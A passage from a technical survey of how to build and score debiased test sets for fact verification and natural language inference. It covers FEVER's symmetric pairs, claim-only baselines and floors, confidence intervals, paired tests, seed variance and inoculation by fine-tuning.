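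The filter also removes other valid claims because they are easy. "Southpaw hasn't been released yet" is reasonable to check, and a verifier should be able to refute it from a sentence that gives the release date, but the filter would probably remove it because of its negative wording. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues object to discarding whole examples because of a single feature. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, so a strict filter could remove the word from the dataset altogether. A test set without negatively worded claims can't show whether a verifier handles ordinary negation.

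The claims that remain after filtering are also more likely to have wrong labels, because a model's correct answer to a mislabelled claim is counted as an error and the claim stays in the set. *Fool Me Twice* reports a manual review of 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong. Two had the wrong label, and two more lacked a necessary piece of evidence. These claims were not chosen with a claim-only filter, but any selection by error carries the same risk. People should therefore recheck the labels after a test set is filtered.

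Filtering can still help a lot. Gardner and colleagues compared SNLI examples that an earlier filtering method had classed as ambiguous with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words were significantly associated with a label in the ambiguous examples, and the reduction included weak cues as well as strong ones.

### Separating training and test data by topic, source or date

The easiest method is to re-split existing data so that each topic, source or period appears in either the training data or the test data, but not both. This is called a disjoint split. A random split puts claims about the same person, from the same website or from the same year in both.

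FEVER, Fool Me Twice and VitaminC split their data by Wikipedia page. VitaminC also puts any page it shares with FEVER in the same split as FEVER does, so that training on one dataset and testing on the other doesn't reuse a page. X-FACT has a test set from fact-checking websites that don't appear in its training data, and the claim-only model described earlier lost most of its advantage there. Splitting by date would help with names such as Barack Obama's, which predict "false" only while people are spreading false stories about the person.

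Another method splits the claims by page, so that the training and test claims are about different pages. This doesn't balance the test set, so a name can still occur mostly in refuted test claims, as "pope innocent" does in the development set of Fool Me Twice. But a model can't have learned that association from the training claims. This protection fails if the model has trained on other data that contains the association.

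Splitting a dataset also fails to remove cues that appear in both the training and test sets. FEVER was split by page, for example, and "did not" remained a cue in both sets. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues suggest collecting training and test data with different procedures. Adding annotators only reduces the effect of individual habits, not habits that come from shared instructions.

A drop in accuracy on claims from a new source or topic is also hard to interpret. The new claims may lack the cues found in the original dataset, but they may also use unfamiliar words, cover harder subjects or come with worse evidence.

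### Can balancing succeed at all?

All these methods assume that we can say which associations a test should remove. Gardner and colleagues give the strictest answer by assuming that no single word should carry information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They accept that "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, and that a system meant only to sort reviews may as well use it. But a test of whether a model understands language has to balance the word, since a competent reader knows that it can also appear in an unfavourable review.

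They also explain why human writers are unlikely to produce balanced data. In their model, a writer thinks of examples without bias but rejects a share r of those in which a word occurs with one label. Among the remaining examples containing the word, the share with the other label rises from one half to 1/(2 − r). If a writer rejects three quarters of the supported claims containing some phrase, 80% of the remaining claims with that phrase will be refuted.

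Collecting more data leaves this percentage unchanged and makes even a slight bias detectable. Such slight biases seem to affect models' predictions. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single words as input, it gave a label 8 to 15 points more probability for words strongly associated with that label than for words that weren't. The strongly associated words included ordinary ones like "for" and "near". The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in context.

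They also analyze how people should edit examples to remove bias. Under strong assumptions of independence, the edited examples are unbiased if the edits change the label half the time. If 80% of the texts containing a word are labeled "positive" and every edit keeps the word, changing all the labels would reduce that share to 20%, while changing half would reduce it to 50%. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label about 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost all the detectable cues disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time and the cues were as strong as before, presumably because the editors had swapped words of praise for words of criticism.

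This rule applies only to the edited examples. VitaminC and the symmetric set also keep the originals, and they change the evidence without changing the claim. The claim's words are therefore balanced across labels, even though every edit changes the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can be carried far enough. They give an example of a training set with four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet a model can get all four right by memorising the two-word phrases. It would then call "not very good" positive, because the phrase contains "very good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words too, and then longer phrases.

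Balancing longer and longer combinations of words eventually destroys the task. The meaning of a text depends on how its words combine, so balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not know whether any level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the task intact, or whether an algorithm could find such a level.

As evidence that balancing fails in practice, they cite a series of datasets built with adversarial filtering or similar methods. The first models scored 59% on SWAG, a test of choosing how a described situation continues, and 47% on its successor, HellaSWAG. Later models reached 86% on SWAG and 93% on HellaSWAG. They interpret this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler cues. The scores alone can't establish that, because larger models may also have become better at the task itself.

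They add that balancing might be undesirable even if it worked. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A model trained on data in which gifts please people only half the time could not learn this assumption.

Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves give part of the reply, since they say that balancing is still useful for removing some cues and deny only that it can remove all of them. Their argument is also mainly about training data, whereas a test set only has to give a low score to a model that uses a particular shortcut and a high score to one that does the task. Balancing one named cue can achieve that. The symmetric set, for example, balances each text separately but keeps the relation between claim and evidence, which determines the label. As expected from their argument, it also keeps cues that depend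 on both texts, such as matching negation.

The point about default assumptions has less force in claim verification, where the evidence is supposed to override what the model learned in training. If the evidence gives Beaverton's population as 86,205, a model should refute the claim that the city has more than 90,000 inhabitants. But a model does need background knowledge to understand the evidence. *Fool Me Twice* gives the example of a sentence saying that Brooklyn is the most populous of New York City's boroughs. It refutes the claim that Manhattan has more residents than Brooklyn, but only for a reader who knows that Manhattan is a borough. A good test set should therefore stop a model from judging claims by its background knowledge, without penalising it for using that knowledge to interpret the evidence.

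### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the researcher already knows the cue and can pay people to write new examples. Researchers should test the finished set with claim-only and evidence-only models whichever method they use, because only the symmetric construction guarantees that neither text alone predicts the label. The methods can also be combined. VitaminC, for example, uses both contrastive evidence and a split by page.

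| Method | What it balances | Main cost | What it leaves in | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive evidence | Each claim, and the evidence where a revision has two opposed claims | Checking revisions and writing claims | Some evidence-only cues, slight word overlap, many claims about numbers | To test whether a verifier responds to a change in the evidence |
| Adversarial writing | Nothing by design, except the number of claims per label if the rules require it | Skilled writers and label checks | Any cue that the writers or target models don't notice | To discover weaknesses that nobody has listed |
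| Filtering with a claim-only model | Claim cues that the filtering model can find, after repeated rounds | Lost examples and a new check of the labels | Subtler cues, cues in the evidence or in both texts, and reversed cues after a single round | When there is plenty of data but no money for writing |
| Splitting by topic, source or date | Nothing within the test set, but cues specific to one topic, source or period no longer carry over from training | Almost none | Wording habits common to both sides, and differences in difficulty | When the suspected cue is a name, a website's style or a period |

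## Calculating the drop and the floor it should be compared with

The drop is a model's accuracy on the standard test set minus its accuracy on the debiased test set, in percentage points. It is hard to interpret without the floor, which is the accuracy that a model using only the claim would reach on the same debiased set. The floor is 50% on a complete symmetric set, but it is lower on the set behind the best-known drops, which leaves out the original pairs.

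### The published drops

Schuster and colleagues published the first figures in 2019, for three models trained on FEVER. ESIM is the older neural network that NSMN builds on. The last column is calculated from the other figures in the table.

| Model | FEVER development set, supported and refuted | New symmetric pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
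| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

Schuster and colleagues later ran BERT five times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Its accuracy averaged 85.85% on the development set and 57.46% on the new pairs, a drop of 28.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points on the development set and 1.6 on the new pairs.

Several groups then trained an ordinary BERT as a baseline for their own debiasing methods. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, reported 56.49% on the symmetric set, and *Learning from others' mistakes* reported 55.13%. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tested the same BERT models on both the 2019 version of the set and the later version with new cases. They reported another baseline in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models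 from Unknown Biases* (2020).

| BERT baseline | Version of the set | Standard | Debiased | Drop (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, five runs | 2019 | 85.85% | 57.46% | 28.4 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Not named, 2019 by calculation | 85.99% | 56.49% | 29.5 |
| *Learning from others' mistakes*, six runs | Not named, probably 2019 | 85.61% | 55.13% | 30.5 |
| *Mind the Trade-off*, five runs | 2019 | 85.8% | 57.9% | 27.9 |
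| *Mind the Trade-off*, same models | Later | 85.8% | 64.4% | 21.4 |
| *Unknown Biases* | Not named, probably later | 85.6% | 63.1% | 22.5 |

The five drops for BERT on the 2019 version, including the original one, lie between 27.9 and 30.5 points, so the original result has replicated well. The later version gives a drop about 6.5 points smaller for the same models. Anyone comparing two drops therefore has to check which version each was measured on, and three of these papers omit this information.

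### Which pairs the 2019 scores cover

The text of the 2019 paper gives NSMN's accuracy on the symmetric test set as 58.7%, but the results table lists this score under the heading "generated". The score therefore seems to cover only the 717 new pairs, not the 239 originals.

Arithmetic confirms this. An accuracy on 717 pairs must be a whole number divided by 717. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report four accuracies to two decimal places, one for the baseline and three for debiased models: 56.49%, 57.60%, 64.02% and 66.25%. These match 405, 413, 459 and 475 correct answers out of 717. Two of the four are impossible on the full 956 pairs, and none is possible on the 712 test pairs of the later version. The match also suggests that each figure comes from a single training run, because an average of several runs would rarely equal a whole number divided by 717.

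BERT probably scores higher on the later version because that version includes the original pairs. If BERT gets 57.9% of the new pairs right and does as well on the originals as on the rest of FEVER (85.8%), its accuracy on complete groups should be (3 × 57.9 + 85.8) / 4 = 64.9%. Utama and colleagues measured 64.4%. The new cases in that version may also differ in other ways, but including the originals is enough to explain the gap.

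Mixing the versions can make a method look much better or worse than it is. In *Unknown Biases*, two comparison scores match those *Mind the Trade-off* reports for the later version. A third, 66.2%, comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who measured it on the 717 pairs. Their method appears to gain 3.1 points over the 63.1% baseline, but they reported a gain of 9.8 points over their own baseline. The table in *Learning from others' mistakes* contains a simpler error, listing ordinary BERT's 57.46% as the result of a debiasing method.

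### The floor on the new pairs

Schuster and colleagues write that judging these pairs from the claim alone would amount to a random guess. That is true of complete groups but not of the 717 new pairs, because they leave out the originals, which a claim-only model is most likely to get right.

In each group, the original claim appears in the original pair and in one new pair, with opposite labels. A claim-only model that answers only "supported" or "refuted" gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. The newly written claim appears in the other two new pairs, also with opposite labels, and the model again gets exactly one right. Out of the three new pairs, it therefore gets one right if it was right on the original pair and two right if it was wrong.

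If a is the model's accuracy on the originals, the average number of right answers per group is a × 1 + (1 − a) × 2 = 2 − a, so

floor = (2 − a) / 3

A model that guesses (a = 0.5) scores 50% on the new pairs, and one that labels every original correctly from the claim alone (a = 1) scores 33.3%. The score falls as the give-away phrases predict the original labels more accurately.

Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only RoBERTa scored 79.09% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Using this as a realistic value of a gives a floor of 40.3%. However, the originals all come from the 81.8% of development pairs that NSMN labelled correctly. A claim-only model that scores 79% overall could score anything from 74% to 97% on such pairs, depending on how often both models are right on the same ones. The floor could therefore be anywhere between 34% and 42% (arithmetic).

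The formula closely matches one published result. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, TinyBERT scored 69.43% on the development set and 43.10% on the symmetric set. A claim-only model with a = 0.6943 would score 43.5% on the new pairs. TinyBERT also received the evidence, but it scored no better than a model that ignored it. The agreement may be partly luck, since TinyBERT's accuracy on the originals themselves is unknown.

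A program that always answers "supported" scores 52.9% on the new pairs. There are 478 pairs with each label, and removing the 99 supported and 140 refuted originals leaves 379 supported and 338 refuted new pairs (379 / 717 = 52.9%). The formula gives the same result with a = 0.414, since the program is right on only 99 of the 239 originals. ESIM's 55.9% is just 3 points higher. There is no reason to expect a model trained on FEVER to answer "supported" every time, so 52.9% is a poor estimate of what a shortcut would score, though it is a useful warning about small margins.

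The score can also fall below the floor, because a model trained on all three FEVER labels, as in Schuster and colleagues' work, may answer "not enough info", which is wrong on every symmetric pair. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists the symmetric set (712 pairs, so the test half of the later version) as having three classes, although it contains only two labels. Researchers can rule out "not enough info" by making the model choose between "supported" and "refuted", and should say so when reporting the score.

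### NSMN worked through

NSMN's accuracy of 58.7% on 717 pairs means it got 421 right. It also got all 239 originals right, because they were chosen on that basis. On the full set it therefore got 660 of 956 right, or 69.0%, which reduces its drop from 23.1 points to 12.8. However, the way the originals were chosen makes this drop too small. If they had been chosen at random, NSMN would presumably have got about 81.8% of them right, for a total accuracy of 64.5%.

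How often did NSMN simply follow the claim? A rough estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that whenever NSMN follows the claim, it gives the answer that was right for the original, so a = 1 and it gets one in three of these decisions right on the new pairs. The second is that it makes no other errors. If f is the share of decisions that follow the claim, its accuracy on the new pairs is

f × 1/3 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 − 2f/3

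Setting this equal to 0.587 gives f = 0.62, so NSMN would have followed the claim in about 62% of its decisions.

The second assumption certainly overstates how often NSMN follows the claim. NSMN made errors on 18.2% of the development pairs, where following the claim usually helps, and about 6% of the symmetric labels are open to dispute. If NSMN is right in only 81.8% of the decisions in which it doesn't follow the claim, f falls from 62% to 48%. Because the group is symmetric, a model that followed the evidence sentence and ignored the claim would produce the same numbers, so the calculation can't show which of the two NSMN followed. The 62% is best treated as an illustration of how far a score of 58.7% is from good verification, not as a measurement of NSMN.

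### Other ways to express the loss

A two-label model can score 50% by guessing, but the drop in points doesn't account for this. One remedy is to calculate the share of its margin above 50% that the model lost. BERT was 36.2 points above 50% on the development set and 8.3 points above it on the new pairs, so it lost 77% of its margin. NSMN lost 73% and ESIM lost 81%. BERT had the largest drop in points, but ESIM lost the largest share of its margin because it started with a smaller one.

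This measure also depends on the version of the test set. For the BERT models in *Mind the Trade-off*, the loss is 78% on the 2019 version and 60% on the later one. The measure wrongly assumes a floor of 50% for both the new pairs and FEVER's development set. The floor is nearer 40% on the new pairs, and a claim-only model scores about 79% on the development set.

Measured from those floors, BERT's 86.2% covers 34% of the distance between 79.1% and a perfect score, and its 58.3% covers 30% of the distance between 40.3% and a perfect score. By this measure, BERT gained about as much from the evidence on one set as on the other, and nearly the whole drop arose because the claim alone no longer helped predict the label. But the result is sensitive to the floor, which comes from RoBERTa, a stronger model. If a claim-only BERT scored 75% on the same claims, the two shares would be 45% and 29%.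 Researchers using this measure should give the claim-only model the same architecture as the full one.

Two further measures use the structure of the groups and need no estimate of a. The first, applied to ALBERT earlier, is how often the model's verdict changes when the evidence changes. This rate is zero for a claim-only model. The second measure is stricter: the share of groups in which the model gets all four pairs right. A claim-only model always gets exactly two pairs right in each group, so its share is also zero.

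| Measure | Claim-only model | Random guess between two labels | NSMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 717 new pairs | 33.3% to 50%, if it does at least as well as guessing on the originals | 50% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on all 956 pairs | 50% | 50% | 69.0% |
| Verdict changes when the evidence changes | 0% | 50% | At least 38% |
| Groups of four wholly right | 0% | 6% | Between 0% and 59% |

Every figure in the table except the 58.7% is derived by arithmetic. As in the ALBERT experiment, accuracy can't exceed 50% plus half the rate of changed verdicts, so NSMN's 69% accuracy on the full set means its verdict changed on at least 38% of claims. The remaining 62%, the same figure as before, is the largest share of claims on which NSMN can have kept the same verdict.

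The last row shows how little overall accuracy indicates about how many whole groups a model gets right. NSMN made 296 errors on the new pairs. If they fell three to a group, they would affect only 99 groups and leave 140 (59%) entirely correct, which would mean the model verifies most facts reliably. If they were spread out, they could affect all 239 groups, and the model would never get a full set of four right. Telling these cases apart requires a count by group, which the FEVER numbers in the file make possible.

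The rate at which a model changes its verdict is most useful alongside its accuracy, because a changed verdict can still be wrong and random guessing changes the verdict half the time. The share of groups a model gets entirely right can understate its ability, because a single wrong label in the test set makes a model that answers correctly fail the whole group. If 6% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a perfect verifier would be scored as entirely right on only 78% of groups of four (0.94⁴).

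### How uncertain the scores are

The 717 pairs stand in for all the pairs that somebody could have written by the same method. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for this situation. For an accuracy s on n independent questions, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. For NSMN's 58.7% the standard error is 1.84 points, which gives an interval of ±3.6 points. The development set is so much larger (13,332 supported and refuted claims) that it adds almost nothing, and the drop of 23.1 points has an interval of about ±3.7. Sampling error can't explain away a drop of this size. It can easily explain the differences among the three models on the new pairs, which are at most 2.8 points.

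On a small test set, scores can also land well above or below the floor by chance. Konior and colleagues shuffled the labels of their 316 claims 10,000 times to find out what a method with no real signal would score. On their scale, where 0.5 is chance, 95% of the results lay between 0.419 and 0.579.

The formula assumes independent questions, and the three new pairs in a group share their texts. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

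SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the model's overall accuracy, and sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error three times the simple one. With three claim-evidence pairs in each group, the error can grow by at most a factor of √3, which would widen NSMN's interval to ±6.2 points.

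Grouping usually makes scores less certain, but on a symmetric set it can make them more certain. A claim-only model that is right on one pair is wrong on its partner, so results within a group are negatively correlated. On complete groups, it always gets two out of four right, so its score has no sampling error. A model that partly follows the claim will fall somewhere in between. Schuster and colleagues published only overall accuracies, so ±3.6 is the best available figure for NSMN, and a new study should calculate its own from the results by group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random instead of single questions.

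Many published evaluations still skip this step. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found the same year that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Why a gain of three points needs more than two scores

Debiasing methods often raise accuracy on the symmetric set by only a few points. A gain of 3 points on 717 pairs is 22 more correct answers. If a researcher treats the two models' scores as independent samples, the interval for the difference is about ±5.1 points, so the true gain could be zero.

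That comparison wastes information, because both models answered the same pairs. In a paired test, the researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's on every pair and calculates the standard error of those differences. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute a difference of zero. What matters is how many pairs the models disagree on:

| Pairs on which only one model is right | New model right | Old model right | Gain and 95% interval |
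|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 3.1 points (0.3 to 5.8) |
| 200 | 111 | 89 | 3.1 points (−0.8 to 6.9) |

Both rows are invented examples with the same net gain of 22. The new model is probably better than the old one in the first row, but the second result is compatible with no improvement. For this net gain, the dividing line is about 125 disagreements, and the two models' overall accuracies aren't enough to tell which side of it a comparison falls on. Grouping matters here too, so the clustered formula should be applied to the differences.

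Even a paired test may miss a real gain of this size. If two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, a researcher would need about 1,700 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points (arithmetic). The two halves of the later symmetric set have 1,420 pairs in total. *evalci* cites Card and colleagues' earlier finding that typical test sets in language processing are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report.

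A paired test compares two trained models, not the methods used to train them. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points between seeds, two single runs of the same method will differ by 3 points or more nearly one time in five. A researcher who trains one ordinary BERT and one debiased BERT could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 2.3 points to 1.0, which makes a 3-point gain much easier to distinguish from seed variation.

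More seeds do not make the test set larger, so treating five runs on 717 pairs as 3,585 independent results would make the interval far too narrow. A study can take both precautions by averaging each method's result on every pair over its seeds, subtracting one method's averages from the other's, and calculating the error of the differences by group. A study that tries many methods also has to allow for the chance that one of them looks good by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models, and *evalci* adjusts its significance tests for the number of comparisons made.

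## Deciding whether a drop shows reliance on shortcuts

BERT's drop of 27.9 points on the 2019 symmetric pairs is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't prove that BERT relied on shortcut cues. A model that relies on a cue loses accuracy when the cue stops predicting the label, as it does in these pairs, but other differences from FEVER's own pairs could also have lowered BERT's score. People wrote the new pairs later and for a different purpose, much of their evidence is false, and some of their labels are doubtful.

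### Unfamiliar or harder examples

Accuracy might instead drop because the new pairs are harder or too unlike the training data. The pairs are not hard for people, since Schuster and colleagues' annotators agreed with 94% of the labels. But a model can still misclassify pairs that people find easy if its training data contained nothing like them.

A better control compares pairs within the symmetric set. On complete groups, a model that sees only the claim gets exactly half the pairs right, so the pairs can be split into those it gets right from the claim's wording and those it gets wrong. The full model should do about equally well on both halves if the new pairs are merely harder, but much worse on the second half if it relies on the wording.

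In the Magic Johnson group, this comparison can't distinguish a model that follows "did not" from one that merely struggles with invented evidence. Both would be right on the two pairs with the original, true evidence and wrong on the two with the invented evidence. The comparison separates these explanations better in groups where the claim-only model gives both claims the same label. The pairs that model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong then contain the same two claims and the same two evidence sentences, combined differently. This test requires the tested model's answer to every pair, but Schuster and colleagues published only overall accuracies.

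### Wrong labels

Researchers can control for wrong labels by having people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, then working out how much of the drop the disputed labels could cause.

Disputed labels can explain only a small part of BERT's drop on the symmetric set. Even if all of the estimated 57 disputed labels were among the 717 new pairs, they would make up 8% of those pairs. A model that judges 86.2% of pairs correctly would then lose at most about 7 points, which leaves some 21 points of BERT's drop that they can't explain.

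### A changed class ratio

Accuracy is an average of the model's accuracy on each label, weighted by how common the labels are. If a model is better at recognising refuted claims than supported ones, a test set with a smaller share of refuted claims will lower its score, even if its accuracy on each label is unchanged.

The change in label ratio hardly matters for the symmetric set. Half of FEVER's supported and refuted development claims are supported, compared with 52.9% of the 2019 new pairs, so the change can't alter a model's accuracy by more than 2.9 points. It matters much more when a test set has a very different ratio and the researcher reports F1 for one label, because precision depends directly on the number of examples with the other label.

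*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a worked example. Its models classify whole news articles as real or fake without using any evidence, so its results don't carry over to claim verification, but its control does. The articles come from ISOT, a widely used corpus that combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged.

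The corpus contains many cues to whether an article is real or fake. The subject field alone gives a perfect F1, because real and fake articles never share a subject label. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and duplicate articles, then trained a linear model on word counts. The model reached an F1 of 0.9905 for the label "fake" on a random split.

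Verma then trained the same kind of model on some subjects and tested it on others, which he calls a topic-disjoint split. F1 fell to 0.8067, but the share of fake articles in the test set had also fallen, from 46.1% to 11.9%. To separate the two changes, Verma kept all the fake test articles and randomly drew enough real ones to bring the fake share back to 46.1%. Averaged over 20 such draws, F1 was 0.9427. The change in class ratio therefore accounted for about 14 of the 18 points lost.

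The counts in this paragraph are calculated from Verma's figures. The topic-disjoint test set has about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The model caught about 1,250 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real articles, or about 530, so its precision was 70%. With the matched ratio, there are about 1,530 real articles, and the same 5.5% error rate on real articles gives 84 false alarms and a precision of 94%.

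The remaining loss is genuine, since the model wrongly flagged only 0.6% of real articles on the random split. The table shows several ways to measure this loss, with results for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that Verma trained on the same articles.

| Measure | Linear model, random split | Linear model, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
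| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1, class ratio matched | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9910 | 0.9475 | 0.9993 | 0.6131 |

Average precision measures how well the model ranks fake articles above real ones, without fixing a cut-off score. It depends on the class ratio, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of fake articles. Verma is therefore mistaken to treat its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as a pure loss of ability, unaffected by that ratio. AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) do not depend on the ratio, and they fell by 1.2 and 4.4 points. The model did worse on every measure, but the 5.2-point fall in average precision is not a reliable estimate of how much ability it lost.

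DistilBERT scored higher than the linear model on the random split but far lower on new topics, where it labelled about 77% of the real articles as fake (by calculation). Its matched F1 of 0.6886 is little better than the 0.63 from labelling every article fake. Much of this poor result comes from a badly placed cut-off. The best cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.8023, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics. The usual check on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the held-out articles came from the training topics, on which DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995. Four further training runs gave similar results.

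The audit also shows why a small drop doesn't prove that a model avoids shortcuts. All the real articles in the topic-disjoint test set still come from Reuters and none of the fake ones do, so a model that recognises Reuters' house style will keep most of its score. To test how widely this cue is spread, Verma deleted the 1,000 words that most influenced a second linear model, which had an F1 of 0.9814. The deleted words included "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, but F1 fell only to 0.926. Balancing a test set on a list of give-away words would therefore have left in most of what this model used.

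As an outside check, Verma tested ISOT-trained models on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The models could have failed simply because the examples were unfamiliar, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. Verma acknowledges this difference in length but calls the test decisive. The result does show that what these models learned from ISOT doesn't help them judge short political claims.

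### Selection against one model

Choosing examples that a model gets right exaggerates its drop because its accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Choosing examples it gets wrong also exaggerates the drop.

A drop in score can look larger when the test uses only claims that the models already labelled correctly. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* tests models on claims with shortened evidence, using only claims that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all labelled correctly with the full evidence. On the claims from HoVer, BERT's macro-F1 was 58 with the shortened evidence, which Atanasova and colleagues describe as a fall of up to 42 points from 100. BERT scored 81 on HoVer's ordinary test claims, which were not selected this way, and the fall from that score is 23 points. The 23-point figure still depends on selection, because they also chose the shortened texts according to whether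 the three models agreed about them.

Testing a model that wasn't used to select the test examples controls for the selection's effect. Schuster and colleagues used NSMN to select the original claim-evidence pairs for the symmetric set, yet BERT's accuracy dropped more than NSMN's (27.9 points against 23.1). Any surplus of give-away phrases from this selection would enlarge BERT's drop and exaggerate its reliance on them. But the surplus wouldn't lower the accuracy of a model that ignored those phrases, so the selection alone can't make a model appear to rely on them.

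### Variation between training runs

Models that differ only in their random seed usually score within a fraction of a point of each other on standard test sets, but Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found larger differences on many test sets built to expose weaknesses. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, they trained BERT and several other models ten times each on natural language inference. The best and worst runs of the same model could be 10 points apart on MultiNLI's numerical stress test, a set of automatically generated examples about quantities.

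They traced the instability by splitting the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model labels example i correctly and 0 if not, and let N be the number of examples. Then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every pair of different examples. The first term comes from individual answers that change from run to run. In a large test set these changes mostly cancel out. The second term comes from answers that change together, which don't cancel out. The table gives the square root of each term for BERT, in points of accuracy. SNLI-hard contains the examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. HANS consists of sentences generated from templates, to test whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.

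| Test set | Standard deviation between runs | From individual answers | From answers that change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Individual answers are about as steady on HANS as on MultiNLI. HANS scores vary because hundreds of examples from the same template are almost the same question, so a model that changes its answer to one tends to change its answer to all of them. People wrote the sentences in SNLI-hard, and scores on it are nearly as stable as on the standard set. Scores on a debiased test set made by inserting "not" into claims by rule would probably vary more like those on HANS.

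Choosing the final model more carefully does not reliably make stress-test scores more stable. Researchers normally save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on standard data, but across saved versions those scores were only weakly related to stress-test scores. Zhou and colleagues instead chose the version that scored best on 80% of each stress test and measured its accuracy on the rest. This raised BERT's average accuracy on the numerical test from 41.1% to 48.2% and reduced the standard deviation from 3.49 to 2.64, but on another stress test the standard deviation tripled. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting several runs along with both parts of the variance.

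BERT's accuracy on the 2019 symmetric pairs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five runs, so variation between runs can't explain a 28-point drop. However, repeating a run measures only the variation within one training procedure. On the later version of the set, Utama and colleagues' BERT averaged 64.4%, while Thorne and Vlachos's averaged 74.8% on the test half, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The two groups may have used different halves of the set or handled the "not enough info" label differently. The 10-point difference between their versions of the same baseline is larger than the gain reported for many debiasing methods.

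### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test of how easily a model can recover from a drop in accuracy. They take a model trained on the original data and train it further on a few examples from the challenge set, meaning any test set built to make models fail. They stop when its accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the new examples. Then they measure its accuracy again on held-out examples from both datasets.

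| Gap on the challenge set | Score on the standard set | Liu and colleagues' reading | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes | Holds | The original training data lacked variety | Negation and word-overlap stress tests |
| Stays open | Holds | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't repair | Spelling-error and length-mismatch stress tests |
| Closes, at least partly | Falls | The two datasets differ systematically, in their labels or their cues | Numerical stress test, Adversarial SQuAD |

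The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't change the right answer but introduces a "not" that can affect the model's prediction. After training on only 100 such examples, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on this test, and it kept its accuracy on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's own training set is more than 3,000 times larger. It seems unlikely that ESIM learned what negation means from so few examples, so it probably could already do the task on these sentences and only had to stop using the word "not" as a cue.

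Quick recovery after inoculation has two possible explanations. The model may have relied on "not" as a cue, or an odd phrase may have caused errors until the model learned to ignore it. One way to distinguish these explanations is to test the inoculated model on a second debiased set that balances the same cue in different wording. If the model has stopped relying on the cue, its accuracy should improve there too.

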